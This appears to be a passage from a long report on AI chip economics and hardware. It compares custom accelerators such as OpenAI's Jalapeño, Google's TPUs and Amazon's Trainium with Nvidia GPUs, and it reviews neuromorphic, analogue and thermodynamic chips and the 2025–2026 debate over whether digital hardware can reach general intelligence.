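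OpenAI also chose to use the same group of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, while many of its competitors use a separate group for each. They separate the jobs because reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth. This works well as long as the mix of work stays the same, but if users start sending longer prompts, requests pile up at the chips that read prompts while those that write answers sit idle. With a single group, any free chip can take the next request, and the chips don't have to send each conversation's cache across the network. OpenAI accepted slightly lower efficiency at any one mix because it expects the mix to keep changing.

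Amazon (2026) makes a similar claim for its own chips, which it designs using data from real workloads, including its customers', instead of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 reaches its full memory bandwidth even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. So fitting a chip to its workload adds some benefit beyond the saving on margins. But all large language models need fast memory, and nothing prevents Nvidia from building a chip that generates text better. A company gets a lasting advantage from fit only if its models differ from everyone else's or it can tune them to the next chip before its rivals see it.

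### The same factories

Buyers often can't get enough GPUs at any price, so a second source can be worth having even if it saves no money. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company needs a lot of compute and that Jalapeño, Nvidia and AMD are all part of meeting that need. A company with a custom chip places its own order with the factory, so it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to decide which customers to serve first.

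Custom chips are usually made in the same factory as Nvidia's, which makes it harder to secure supply. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that Jalapeño is made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin uses the same process, and each of its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, is about as large as Jalapeño's. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia and AMD want as well. According to TechSpot, Amazon's chip chief, Peter DeSantis, told Bloomberg that the main challenge for Trainium4, the company's next chip, would be getting enough supply from TSMC.

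A custom chip can still raise the world's total output if it makes better use of whatever is scarce. Jalapeño's 4-bit peak is 13.4 quadrillion FLOP/s per die, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for Rubin. If factory capacity is scarce, making Jalapeño instead of Rubin yields about a quarter less peak arithmetic, although memory bandwidth matters more for generating text. If power is scarce, Jalapeño does as well or better, because it draws 700 watts and a Rubin die draws between 900 and 1,150. OpenAI optimised for power because, according to Shan and colleagues, electricity in its data centres limits it more than money does.

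Google has a similar problem. Patel and colleagues report that it couldn't deploy TPUs as fast as it wanted in 2025, mainly because it lacked powered data centres. Agreeing a contract with a new data-centre supplier often took up to three years. Owning the chip design didn't help with either problem, so Google guaranteed the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller company that could sign contracts faster.

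Nvidia can also outbid most of its customers for factory capacity, and a first-time designer ordering 100,000 chips is a small customer by comparison. Nvidia's supply commitments, mostly advance orders, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer.

### China's restricted access

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to want a domestic chip, because they can't count on being allowed to buy Nvidia's. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then partly relaxed them later that year. Nvidia assumes no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

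Under these conditions, Huawei's Ascend chips could cost much more per useful FLOP than a GB300 and still be worth buying, since the alternative may be no chip at all. Huawei also gains customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Even so, its chips made up only about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Manufacturing holds Huawei back. The United States and its allies restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, finished processor dies and the most advanced lithography machines, so Huawei's separate supply chain can't yet match TSMC's. A company that can design an accelerator but can't get it made has little protection against a shortage. OpenAI and Amazon would be in the same position if they lost access to TSMC.

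Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million. The million Ironwood chips that Google agreed to supply to Anthropic have a combined peak speed of about 2.3 million H100s, so that one contract covers about as much computing power as all of China had.

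Chinese laboratories have nevertheless produced strong models, partly by using less hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. It also developed a way to compress the key-value cache, which eases the memory limit on long conversations. SemiAnalysis used DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models to test chips in 2026, and the American coding tool Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The shortage of chips is likely to hurt these laboratories more when they want to run many large experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users than it has in training good models.

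### Savings from chips that nobody has installed

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia GPUs because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead, even though it hadn't used any. In their account, Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI rather than lower its prices, because falling margins would alarm its shareholders.

An investment from Nvidia saves a laboratory less than a discount of the same size would, because the laboratory gives up shares in return. If a laboratory orders $100 billion of GPUs and Nvidia buys $30 billion of its shares, the laboratory has to find only $70 billion elsewhere, but it now owns less of itself. If Nvidia paid what any other investor would have paid, the laboratory has raised money but saved nothing. It gains only to the extent that Nvidia offers better terms than others or invests when others won't.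 Nobody outside the two companies knows what Nvidia would have offered if TPUs had not existed. The 30% estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the saving.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall only to 71 or 72% in the next quarter, which is consistent with the idea that it avoids open price cuts. It can also use its investments against competitors. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave, Nebius and several other cloud companies give those companies a reason to keep TPUs out of their data centres.

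### From owners to sellers

In 2025 Google began supplying TPUs for other companies' data centres as well as renting them out in its own cloud. In October, Google and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom will sell 400,000 Ironwood TPUs directly to Anthropic in finished racks for about $10 billion, and Anthropic will rent the other 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion. At $1.60 per chip per hour, $42 billion covers almost exactly five years of constant use. A purchased chip costs about $25,000 and a rented one about $70,000 over the five years, but the rent includes power, data-centre space and Google's profit.

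With a million Ironwood chips at 40% utilisation, Anthropic could repeat the largest known training run in about six days, but it will use many of them to serve customers. Google is also a major investor in Anthropic, though without voting rights.

Amazon has followed the same path more slowly. Chen (2026) reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's chip business passed $25 billion in annualised revenue in the summer of 2026. Jassy said then that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centres it doesn't run. In October he said Amazon intended to start in late 2027, selling complete systems at first. He also told investors that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter by using Amazon's custom chips, but that figure includes Graviton, an ordinary CPU.

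Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, think Amazon has a good opportunity to sell chips to outsiders because established sellers charge large markups. In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna, its chip division, out of its cloud business, so the division's managers are now responsible for its profits. Selling to outsiders also spreads the design cost over more chips and makes Amazon a bigger customer at TSMC.

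### What the owner keeps

When Google rents Ironwood chips to a rival, it gives up most of its cost advantage over that rival. By the estimates in the earlier table, Google gets 2.6 times as much useful computing per dollar as a company using GB300s, but only 1.25 times as much as Anthropic with its rented TPUs. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year, that shrinks Google's lead from about seven and a half months to under two. In return, Google earns roughly 32 cents an hour above its cost on each chip, or about $1.7 billion a year on 600,000 chips.

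This may be a good trade. If Google refused to sell, Anthropic could still turn to Amazon or Nvidia, and Google would lose the revenue without keeping its lead. The trade looks worse if chips are so scarce that Google is giving a competitor capacity it couldn't get elsewhere.

The owner also keeps some advantages that don't appear in the price. It decides who gets chips in a shortage, and it gets the next generation early. In late 2025 Google still hadn't published the compiler that translates programs for TPUs or the software that trains a model across several pods. Outside users complained that they couldn't work out why their programs failed. Anthropic partly solved this problem by hiring people who had worked on TPUs at Google.

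The results so far suggest that these remaining advantages aren't decisive. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues considered Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. Google had trained its model entirely on its own chips, while Anthropic had used several kinds of hardware designed by other companies, including TPUs. Cheap computing may well have helped both companies, but Anthropic could get it without designing its own chips. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of its own chips but no model in that class.

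Anthropic already gets good prices from two suppliers, so its interest in its own chip needs some explanation. One reason may be that it doesn't want to rely on Google and Amazon, which both sell models that compete with Claude. Another possible reason is the size of its computing bill. At around $40 billion a year, a saving of 5% would cover the illustrative design cost of $500 million in three months.

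### Nvidia's sales and the cost of switching

Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion, according to Nvidia, despite claims that custom chips are much cheaper. More than half of that revenue came from the largest cloud companies, several of which make custom chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips, and its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing power in use. The average Nvidia chip was therefore about twice as powerful as the average chip from other designers.

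Nvidia's data-centre sales are about 17 times those of Amazon's chip business, but this overstates Nvidia's lead because a dollar buys more computing from Amazon. A company can also lose market share while its sales grow rapidly. Still, these figures don't suggest that buyers are leaving Nvidia. They need so much computing power that they buy whatever chips they can get, and few others are available in the same numbers as Nvidia's.

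Many also stay because of software. Meta's researchers used TPUs from 2020, but Google's support for PyTorch, the programming framework they preferred, was poor, and Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023. In *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, Schultz (2026) says that 85% of AI developers use PyTorch and concedes that moving to a new chip used to mean rewriting and rechecking months of work. Google and Amazon are trying to fix this. In October 2026, Amazon released a tool that is meant to run existing PyTorch programs on Trainium with only one setting changed.

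Engineers at SemiAnalysis tried Trainium3 with the new software for a couple of weeks. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that the engineers liked it but ran into several bugs and thought it was "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They explain that the gap matters more for research than for inference. A company that serves one model to millions of people can justify tuning it by hand, and Anthropic already runs Claude on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Researchers constantly try new designs, and each may use an operation that nobody has yet written efficiently for the chip.

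AI is making it cheaper to write software for custom chips. OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, wrote much of the code that runs DeepSeek's models on Jalapeño, including routines for their compressed cache that OpenAI had never needed before. Shan and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's software advantage may be over, but that seems premature, since OpenAI has some of the world's best engineers and unlimited use of its own models. The start-up Reactor is a more typical case. It began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 with help from a few Amazon employees and a large number of AI agents. The model was running within a couple of months, but Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

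## Brain-like, analogue and other unconventional chips, from 1990 to 2026

TPUs, Trainium and Jalapeño have the same basic design as the GPUs they compete with. Clocked digital circuits do the arithmetic, and a separate memory holds most of the numbers. Some engineers think general intelligence needs a different design. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new type of processor, possibly modelled on the brain. Tan's benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts.

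### Mead's energy argument

Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, made the same comparison 36 years earlier and gave the field the name "neuromorphic". In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that a microprocessor used about 10^-7 joules per operation. By his count, the brain did 10^16 operations per second on a few watts, or about 10^-16 joules each, a billionth as much. He expected digital chips to become about 100 times as efficient before they reached physical limits, at which point matching one brain would still take 10 megawatts.

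Mead calculated that switching a single transistor took about a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. Of that gap, a factor of 100 came from charging the wires between transistors, and a factor of 10,000 from switching thousands of transistors for each operation. Designers could recover much of the first factor, even on digital chips, by moving data shorter distances, as Google later did with the TPU. To recover the second, they would have to stop building arithmetic out of ones and zeros and use the physics of the transistor directly. For example, currents that flow into the same wire add up without any adding circuit. Mead's group built artificial retinas this way that used about 10^-11 joules per operation, 10,000 times less than digital chips of the time but 100,000 times more than his figure for the brain.

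Mead's forecast for digital chips was far too pessimistic. At its peak rate, OpenAI's Jalapeño would use about 520 watts to do 10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/19,000 of the 10 megawatts Mead predicted. Those are 4-bit operations, simpler than the ones he had in mind, but that hardly explains the whole difference.

Mead's case for brain-like chips was about energy. He didn't argue that digital computers could never match a brain, and he thought electronics could emulate anything the nervous system does once people understood the principles.

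### How a spiking chip works

Most neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total, which leaks away over time and rises when spikes arrive:

new total = 0.9 × old total + weights of the arriving spikes

When the total reaches a threshold, say 1, the neuron sends a spike and resets to zero. Suppose each incoming spike has a weight of 0.4. Three spikes in a row take the total to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so the neuron fires. If the middle spike is missing, the total goes to 0.4, 0.36 and 0.72, and the neuron does not fire. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of spikes as well as their number.

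The chip stores each neuron's total and weights beside the circuits that use them, and a circuit works only when a spike arrives. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a conventional chip normally does a million multiplications at each step. If only 2% of the inputs spike, a spiking chip does 20,000 additions and no multiplications. If all of them spike, it does a million additions and also delivers a thousand messages. Xu and colleagues conclude that the energy advantage shrinks as activity rises, and that it is most dependable in sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything.

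### Loihi 2 on small tasks

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores that work without a common clock but synchronize at the end of each step. Researchers have measured large energy savings with it, mostly on small tasks.

*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) compared a system of 16 Loihi 2 chips with Nvidia's V100S GPU at recognising the sound of a faulty machine. The Loihi 2 system was more than three times as fast and used 132 times less dynamic energy, which is the energy used beyond what a chip draws when idle. Its total energy per sample was 0.82 millijoules, compared with 9.5 for the GPU, so its electricity would cost about a twelfth as much.

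In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, using over 1,000 times less energy than a CPU. Both the learning and the simulation ran on the chip. Balancing the pole is a standard beginner's exercise in machine learning, but the experiment shows learning as well as inference. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) found a much smaller advantage, at least threefold, in removing noise from speech in real time. The comparison was with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power GPU module, running at 32-bit precision, so a better-tuned GPU program might have narrowed the gap.

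Loihi 2 is sometimes slower than a GPU. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested a method for describing an image with as few features as possible. The GPU finished sooner but used much more dynamic energy.

Carlsmith used the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a warning about brain estimates. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) ran models of the worm's nervous system 514 to 1,211 times as fast as NEURON, a standard simulation program, ran them on a Jetson. The speedup grew with the size of the model. But earlier simulations of the worm were probably limited by something other than computing power.

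### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to today's AI. It adapts a language model with 370 million parameters to run on the chip. Each of the model's weights is −1, 0 or 1, so addition and subtraction replace matrix multiplication. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing key-value cache.

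The table gives their results for texts of 16,000 tokens, with one request at a time. The transformers have a similar number of parameters.

| | Loihi 2 | H100, same model | H100, transformer | Jetson, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 9,800 | 8,200 | 1,200 |
| Reading, tokens per second | 6,632 | 84,600 | 60,500 | 1,440 |
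| Reading, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 11.5 |

Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as the H100 running the same model and used 1/24 of the energy per token. The H100 was 13 times as fast at processing prompts, where it can handle many tokens at once, and used a quarter of the energy Loihi 2 did. The text generation test left most of the H100 idle. If the H100 had served 24 conversations at once, with the same speed for each and the same total power, it would have used no more energy per token than Loihi 2.

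The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from an early version, which further work could improve. The model was also weak, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a conventional model with 35% more parameters. The experiment is reasonable evidence for using neuromorphic chips in a device with one user and a small battery, but it doesn't show that they would be cheaper in a data centre.

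### Hala Point

Intel (2024) put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Hala Point has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel calls it a research prototype.

Intel advertised 15 trillion operations per second per watt on "conventional deep neural networks". According to a footnote, Intel tested a network of 14,784 identical layers, with nine tenths of the connections removed and only 10% of the neurons active, and fed it random noise. The figure measures how efficiently the chips move signals through a very sparse network that does nothing useful.

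Hala Point is also far less efficient than a brain, so a brain-like design evidently doesn't guarantee brain-like efficiency when the parts are still silicon transistors. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses, the low end of Carlsmith's range, would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Intel reports that Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times as fast as a human brain, which reduces the gap to a factor of 5,000.

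*A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) points out that common efficiency measures for these chips count the work at neurons and synapses but omit the overhead of sending messages between them, which can be large, especially in big systems. The paper also repeats a call from within the field for benchmarks on important real tasks, which would make results like Intel's easier to judge.

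### NorthPole and Tianjic

IBM's NorthPole chip uses only part of the idea. Its brain-inspired predecessor, TrueNorth (2014), used spikes. NorthPole is a clocked chip that does ordinary low-precision arithmetic, but it has no memory outside the chip and spreads its internal memory among the cores. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on an image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable process, and its response time was 22 times shorter. StatNano (2023) identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, which was six years old by then, so the test is a fair comparison of the designs but not of what a customer could buy in 2023.

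A year later, IBM's Dharmendra Modha reported that NorthPole could run a language model with 3 billion parameters at under a millisecond per token for each user. When users needed answers that fast, it was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a much newer 4-nanometre GPU. A GPU has to use small batches to respond that quickly and therefore spends most of its time fetching weights, which NorthPole keeps on the chip.

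This design limits memory capacity. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. The rack can run three copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, or one copy of a model with 70 billion. The larger model would fit in the memory of a single Ironwood, but the rack has about 500 times an Ironwood's memory bandwidth. NorthPole is built for inference, so the models have to be trained on other machines. Its gains come from placing memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and Cerebras gets similar gains this way without calling its chip brain-like.

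The Tianjic chip, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, came with the most explicit claim about general intelligence. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (Nature, 2019) describes the chip, which runs spiking networks and ordinary neural networks side by side. According to Tsinghua University's *Professor Luping Shi’s team published a cover paper in Nature*, the team reasoned that AGI would probably combine methods from computer science and neuroscience, and would therefore need a chip that could run both. Tsinghua University says Tianjic is ten times as fast as TrueNorth.

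In the demonstration, one Tianjic chip controlled a riderless bicycle, keeping it upright, recognising spoken commands, following a person and steering around obstacles. Running several different networks at once on a low-power chip was an engineering achievement. But engineers had chosen these separate skills for the bicycle, and the demonstration didn't test whether the system could learn an unfamiliar task, which is closer to what "general" means. It also didn't show that the networks needed Tianjic. Language models on GPUs have since become far more general without a hybrid chip.

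### Analogue chips that compute in memory

The chips above are digital, whereas an analogue chip represents numbers as physical quantities, as Mead's retinas did. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, describes how such a chip could run a neural network. Each weight is stored as an electric charge trapped in a transistor, as in a phone's flash memory. The input is a voltage, and the current through the transistor is roughly the weight times the voltage. All the transistors for one output share a wire, where their currents add up. The chip therefore multiplies a list of inputs by a whole matrix in one step, without moving any weights.

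Mead sketched a chip for a trillion weights, nearly six times as many as GPT-3 has. It would have 400 layers, each with 50,000 inputs and 50,000 outputs. If the memory cells were 30 nanometres wide, each layer would be 1.5 millimetres across, and all 400 would fit on a square 30 millimetres on a side, only slightly larger than the biggest GPUs. He estimated that the chip could use one ten-thousandth of the power of a digital chip that stored all its weights internally.

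Mead also acknowledged difficulties. A digital circuit restores each signal to a one or zero at every step, but noise builds up from layer to layer in an analogue circuit, so the chip would have to clean up its signals digitally every few layers. Transistors also differ slightly from one another, so the programming equipment has to adjust each weight, measure it, and repeat until it is right. At a microsecond per weight, programming a trillion weights one by one would take eleven and a half days. Mead thought analogue circuits might be even more valuable for training, but considered this speculative and dependent on major inventions.

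Xu and colleagues add that converting between analogue and digital signals can use up much of the saving. The cells are also a poor fit for a transformer's key-value cache, which changes with every token. If matrix multiplication by fixed weights uses 80% of a chip's energy and analogue circuits make it 100 times as efficient, total energy use falls to 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of what it was. The whole chip therefore becomes only 4.8 times as efficient.

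### Thermodynamic chips

Thermodynamic chips use noise to compute. Their basic part is a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1 because of the heat in its transistors. An input voltage sets how often it is 1. In the usual formula, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−input)), which gives 50% for an input of 0 and 88% for an input of 2. If each circuit's input depends on its neighbours, the network settles into random patterns, some much more likely than others. Training adjusts the connections until the likely patterns resemble real data, such as photographs. A GPU can do the same, but it has to calculate every random number.

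Extropic, an American start-up, announced a small prototype in October 2025 and planned a larger chip for 2026. Its researchers estimated that their design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They based the estimate on a model of future hardware, and the benchmark images were tiny pictures of clothing. Unconventional AI, founded by Naveen Rao, who had co-founded the chip start-up Nervana, raised $475 million in December 2025 before it had shown a chip. It aims to use the physics of circuits to approach the brain's efficiency. Neither company had run a large language model on its own hardware by the end of 2025.

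### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create the 2012 ImageNet network, described a more fundamental drawback of analogue hardware in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper from December 2022. He observed that computer science depends on separating software from hardware. Any working copy of a digital chip can run the same weights, so a model can still be used after the machine it was trained on breaks. Chips could be cheap and use very little power if engineers let each one differ slightly and learn to use its own quirks. But a chip's weights would then be useless on any other chip, and its knowledge would be lost when it broke, so Hinton called this mortal computation.

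It also rules out backpropagation, the usual training method, because that requires an exact description of the forward pass. Hinton proposed an alternative in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, without a backward pass. On small problems it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised a little less well.

Transferring what a model has learned would be much slower without the ability to copy weights. An Ironwood can send the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model to a neighbouring chip in about a quarter of a second. A mortal chip would have to train another chip by example. If it did this with text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could carry at most 17 bits, so matching the number of bits in the weights would take 66 billion tokens. One Ironwood would need 46 days to write them at its best rate. The second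 chip may not need every bit, and it would learn faster if it also received the probability of every other possible token, but the difference would still be enormous.

Mortal chips couldn't split up training either, because averaging their gradients would be meaningless if the same weight had a different function on each chip.

These drawbacks apply only to chips whose training adapts to the physical quirks of each individual chip. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are digital, so their weights can be copied exactly. Mead's analogue chip is in between, because a factory could program many of them from one digital master copy.

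### The 20-watt comparison

Much of the power gap between conventional AI and the 20-watt brain disappears when a chip is busy, because its power is shared among many users. *Hurdles on the road to AGI* puts the power of a data centre at 1,000 to 10,000 times the brain's, but a brain serves only one person. An Ironwood chip that draws about 1,000 watts and generates text for 316 users uses about 3 watts per user. If long conversations fill its memory and limit it to 32 users, it uses about 31 watts per user. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre, and the 70-billion-parameter model they assume isn't a general intelligence.

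The brain compares better on the energy used for learning. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Training that same model on 10 trillion tokens, on Ironwoods at 40% utilisation, would take about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, or 360 times as much. But the developer can train the model once and then copy it. With more than 360 copies in use, the training energy per copy is lower than the brain's 20-year total. Mortal chips would lose this advantage, so it is questionable whether they are worth using unless they also learn from far less experience.

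Low power matters most for machines that have to carry their own battery, which data centres don't. A robot that could think on 20 watts would be very useful, but today's chips may never make that possible.

### What universality does and doesn't guarantee

The claim that no number of conventional chips could produce AGI conflicts with one of the oldest results in computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any procedure that can be written as a list of exact steps. Ordinary computers can do the same, given enough memory and time. A GPU cluster can therefore run any algorithm that Loihi 2 can run and produce identical output.

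A digital computer can imitate an analogue chip, even though the chip's signals vary continuously, because every real signal contains noise. If the noise is a thousandth of the signal's range, about 10 bits are enough to record everything the next circuit can reliably detect. The computer can use a few more bits and add random numbers to imitate the noise. It won't reproduce one particular run of the chip exactly, because noise makes each run different.

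The argument assumes that whatever the brain does to produce intelligence is computable. Most researchers accept this because no known process in the brain clearly violates it, but it hasn't been proved. Universality also doesn't guarantee speed. If a cluster simulated a brain a thousand times slower than real time, a 20-year education would take 20,000 years. Universality doesn't help anyone find the right algorithm either, though new hardware might if it made neglected ideas easier to try, as GPUs did for neural networks.

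### Three claimed barriers to emulating a brain

In the preprint *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) argues that conventional chips are in practice too slow and power-hungry for AGI. He claims three formal barriers, in communication, memory bandwidth and energy, but analyses only one route to AGI, emulating a brain neuron by neuron. He states that the analysis excludes other routes, such as larger transformers, and that the barriers are lower bounds on the resources needed, not proofs of impossibility. He estimates that 10,000 to a million GPUs could overcome them.

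He bases his communication barrier on geometry. The brain is wired in three dimensions and a chip is flat, so messages between the chip's two halves have less room to cross. For N neurons with F connections each, he derives an overhead that grows as N^(1/6) × F. For 86 billion neurons, he gives N^(1/6) as 660, but it is about 66, so his estimate of the overhead is ten times too high. The formula also leaves out an unknown constant, so it shows how the overhead grows but can't give an actual number of messages.

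The physical premise is doubtful too. Chips in a cluster can be connected in a three-dimensional grid, as Google has done with its TPUs since TPU v4. An electronic link can also carry billions of signals per second, while a nerve fibre carries about one per second, so a single link can carry the signals of a great many fibres. In 1990, Mead noted that the human cortex is itself basically a sheet, about a metre on each side and a millimetre thick, and concluded that flat silicon was not a serious limitation.

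The bandwidth barrier is a straightforward multiplication:

86 billion neurons × 1 spike per second × 7,000 connections × 8 bytes ≈ 4.8 × 10^15 bytes per second

Mishra compares this requirement with the memory bandwidth of one H100, which is too small by a factor of 1,400, but nobody would try to emulate a brain on one GPU. An Ironwood pod has a total memory bandwidth of about 67 × 10^15 bytes per second, 14 times what he requires. He is right that a brain's connections are scattered through memory, which can cut the usable bandwidth to between 1% and 10% of the total. One pod is still enough at 10%, but the job takes about seven at 1%.

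For the energy barrier, Mishra assumes that an H100 uses 60 picojoules per operation, based on 10^13 operations per second. The chip's 16-bit peak is about 100 times that rate, so the energy per operation should be below 1 picojoule. Memory is the main expense. He assumes 400 terabytes of synaptic weights, which would fill the memory of about 2,100 Ironwood chips. They would draw roughly 2 megawatts, within his range of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts. They would cost about $3,300 an hour at the hourly rate of $1.60 per chip that Anthropic reportedly pays. That is far too much to pay for one ordinary worker, but a large laboratory could easily afford it for an experiment.

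Mishra instead proposes a stack of neuromorphic layers connected by light, with a target of a billion neurons on 500 watts or less. At the scale of a human brain, that comes to 43 kilowatts, about a fiftieth of what the Ironwoods would draw but still 2,000 times what the brain uses. Manufacturing it would also be hard. *Hurdles on the road to AGI* considers three-dimensional circuits within a single chip impractical because they need too many processing steps, and lists cooling and reliability among the problems with stacking separate chips.

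### Consciousness and ability

Some arguments for a different kind of machine are about consciousness. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. On this theory, a conventional computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and have almost no experience, because its circuits are connected differently. A neuromorphic chip with brain-like connections might be conscious while running the same network. Both machines would give the same answers, so although the theory could matter a great deal for how people ought to treat each one, it doesn't predict that either would be less capable.

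The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematical understanding can't come from following an algorithm. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true. He suggested that this understanding depends on undiscovered physics in the brain. If he were right, universality wouldn't apply to the brain, and neither a GPU nor a digital neuromorphic chip would be enough.

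The usual reply is that a mathematician can recognise a system's unprovable statement as true only by knowing that the system is consistent. People don't know this about their own reasoning, and they often make mistakes. A computer allowed to make mistakes could reason in the same way. Even if Penrose were right about mathematical insight, most cognitive work doesn't depend on it, so a conventional machine might meet the working definition of AGI without being conscious.

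## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether digital chips can reach general intelligence

A digital computer may be able to run any computable mind in principle but never do so in practice, because chips could stop improving before anyone can afford a large enough machine. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University, whose research on running neural networks at low precision helped produce some of the gains he now considers exhausted, made roughly this argument in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. A week later, Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes GPU routines at the cloud company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

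### The cost of moving data

Dettmers starts from the idea that a computer has to bring together information from different places before it can do useful arithmetic on it. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but the data still has to travel. He gives the example of the three levels of cache in an ordinary processor. All three use the same kind of memory, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic circuits.

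He says the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a bare wire, but designers put amplifiers in long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. His main point, which doesn't depend on the square, is that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. With an Ironwood's memory bandwidth, such a chip would have to use every byte it fetched about 1.4 million times to stay busy, compared with about 316 times for an Ironwood.

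Hennessy's slides from January 2026, *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, support this part of the argument by showing that on-chip memory shrinks more slowly than arithmetic circuits from one manufacturing process to the next. On Google's TPU v2, memory took up 44% of the chip and arithmetic 39%. If a new process halved the space for arithmetic and left the rest unchanged, the chip would shrink by only a fifth. High-bandwidth memory has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the energy per access, but it does not deliver the first byte any sooner.

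These are limits of silicon, wires and memory as people now make them, and the laws of physics allow far more efficient chips. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, while an Ironwood drawing 1,000 watts uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 100,000 times the minimum. Nobody knows how to build a chip close to that minimum, so Dettmers could still be right about the next few years.

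He also thinks the transformer is close to the most efficient design physically possible, which would leave little for software to improve, but he gives no calculation. DeepSeek's compressed key-value cache is a counterexample, since it greatly reduced the data a transformer has to fetch for each token.

### Gains that can happen only once

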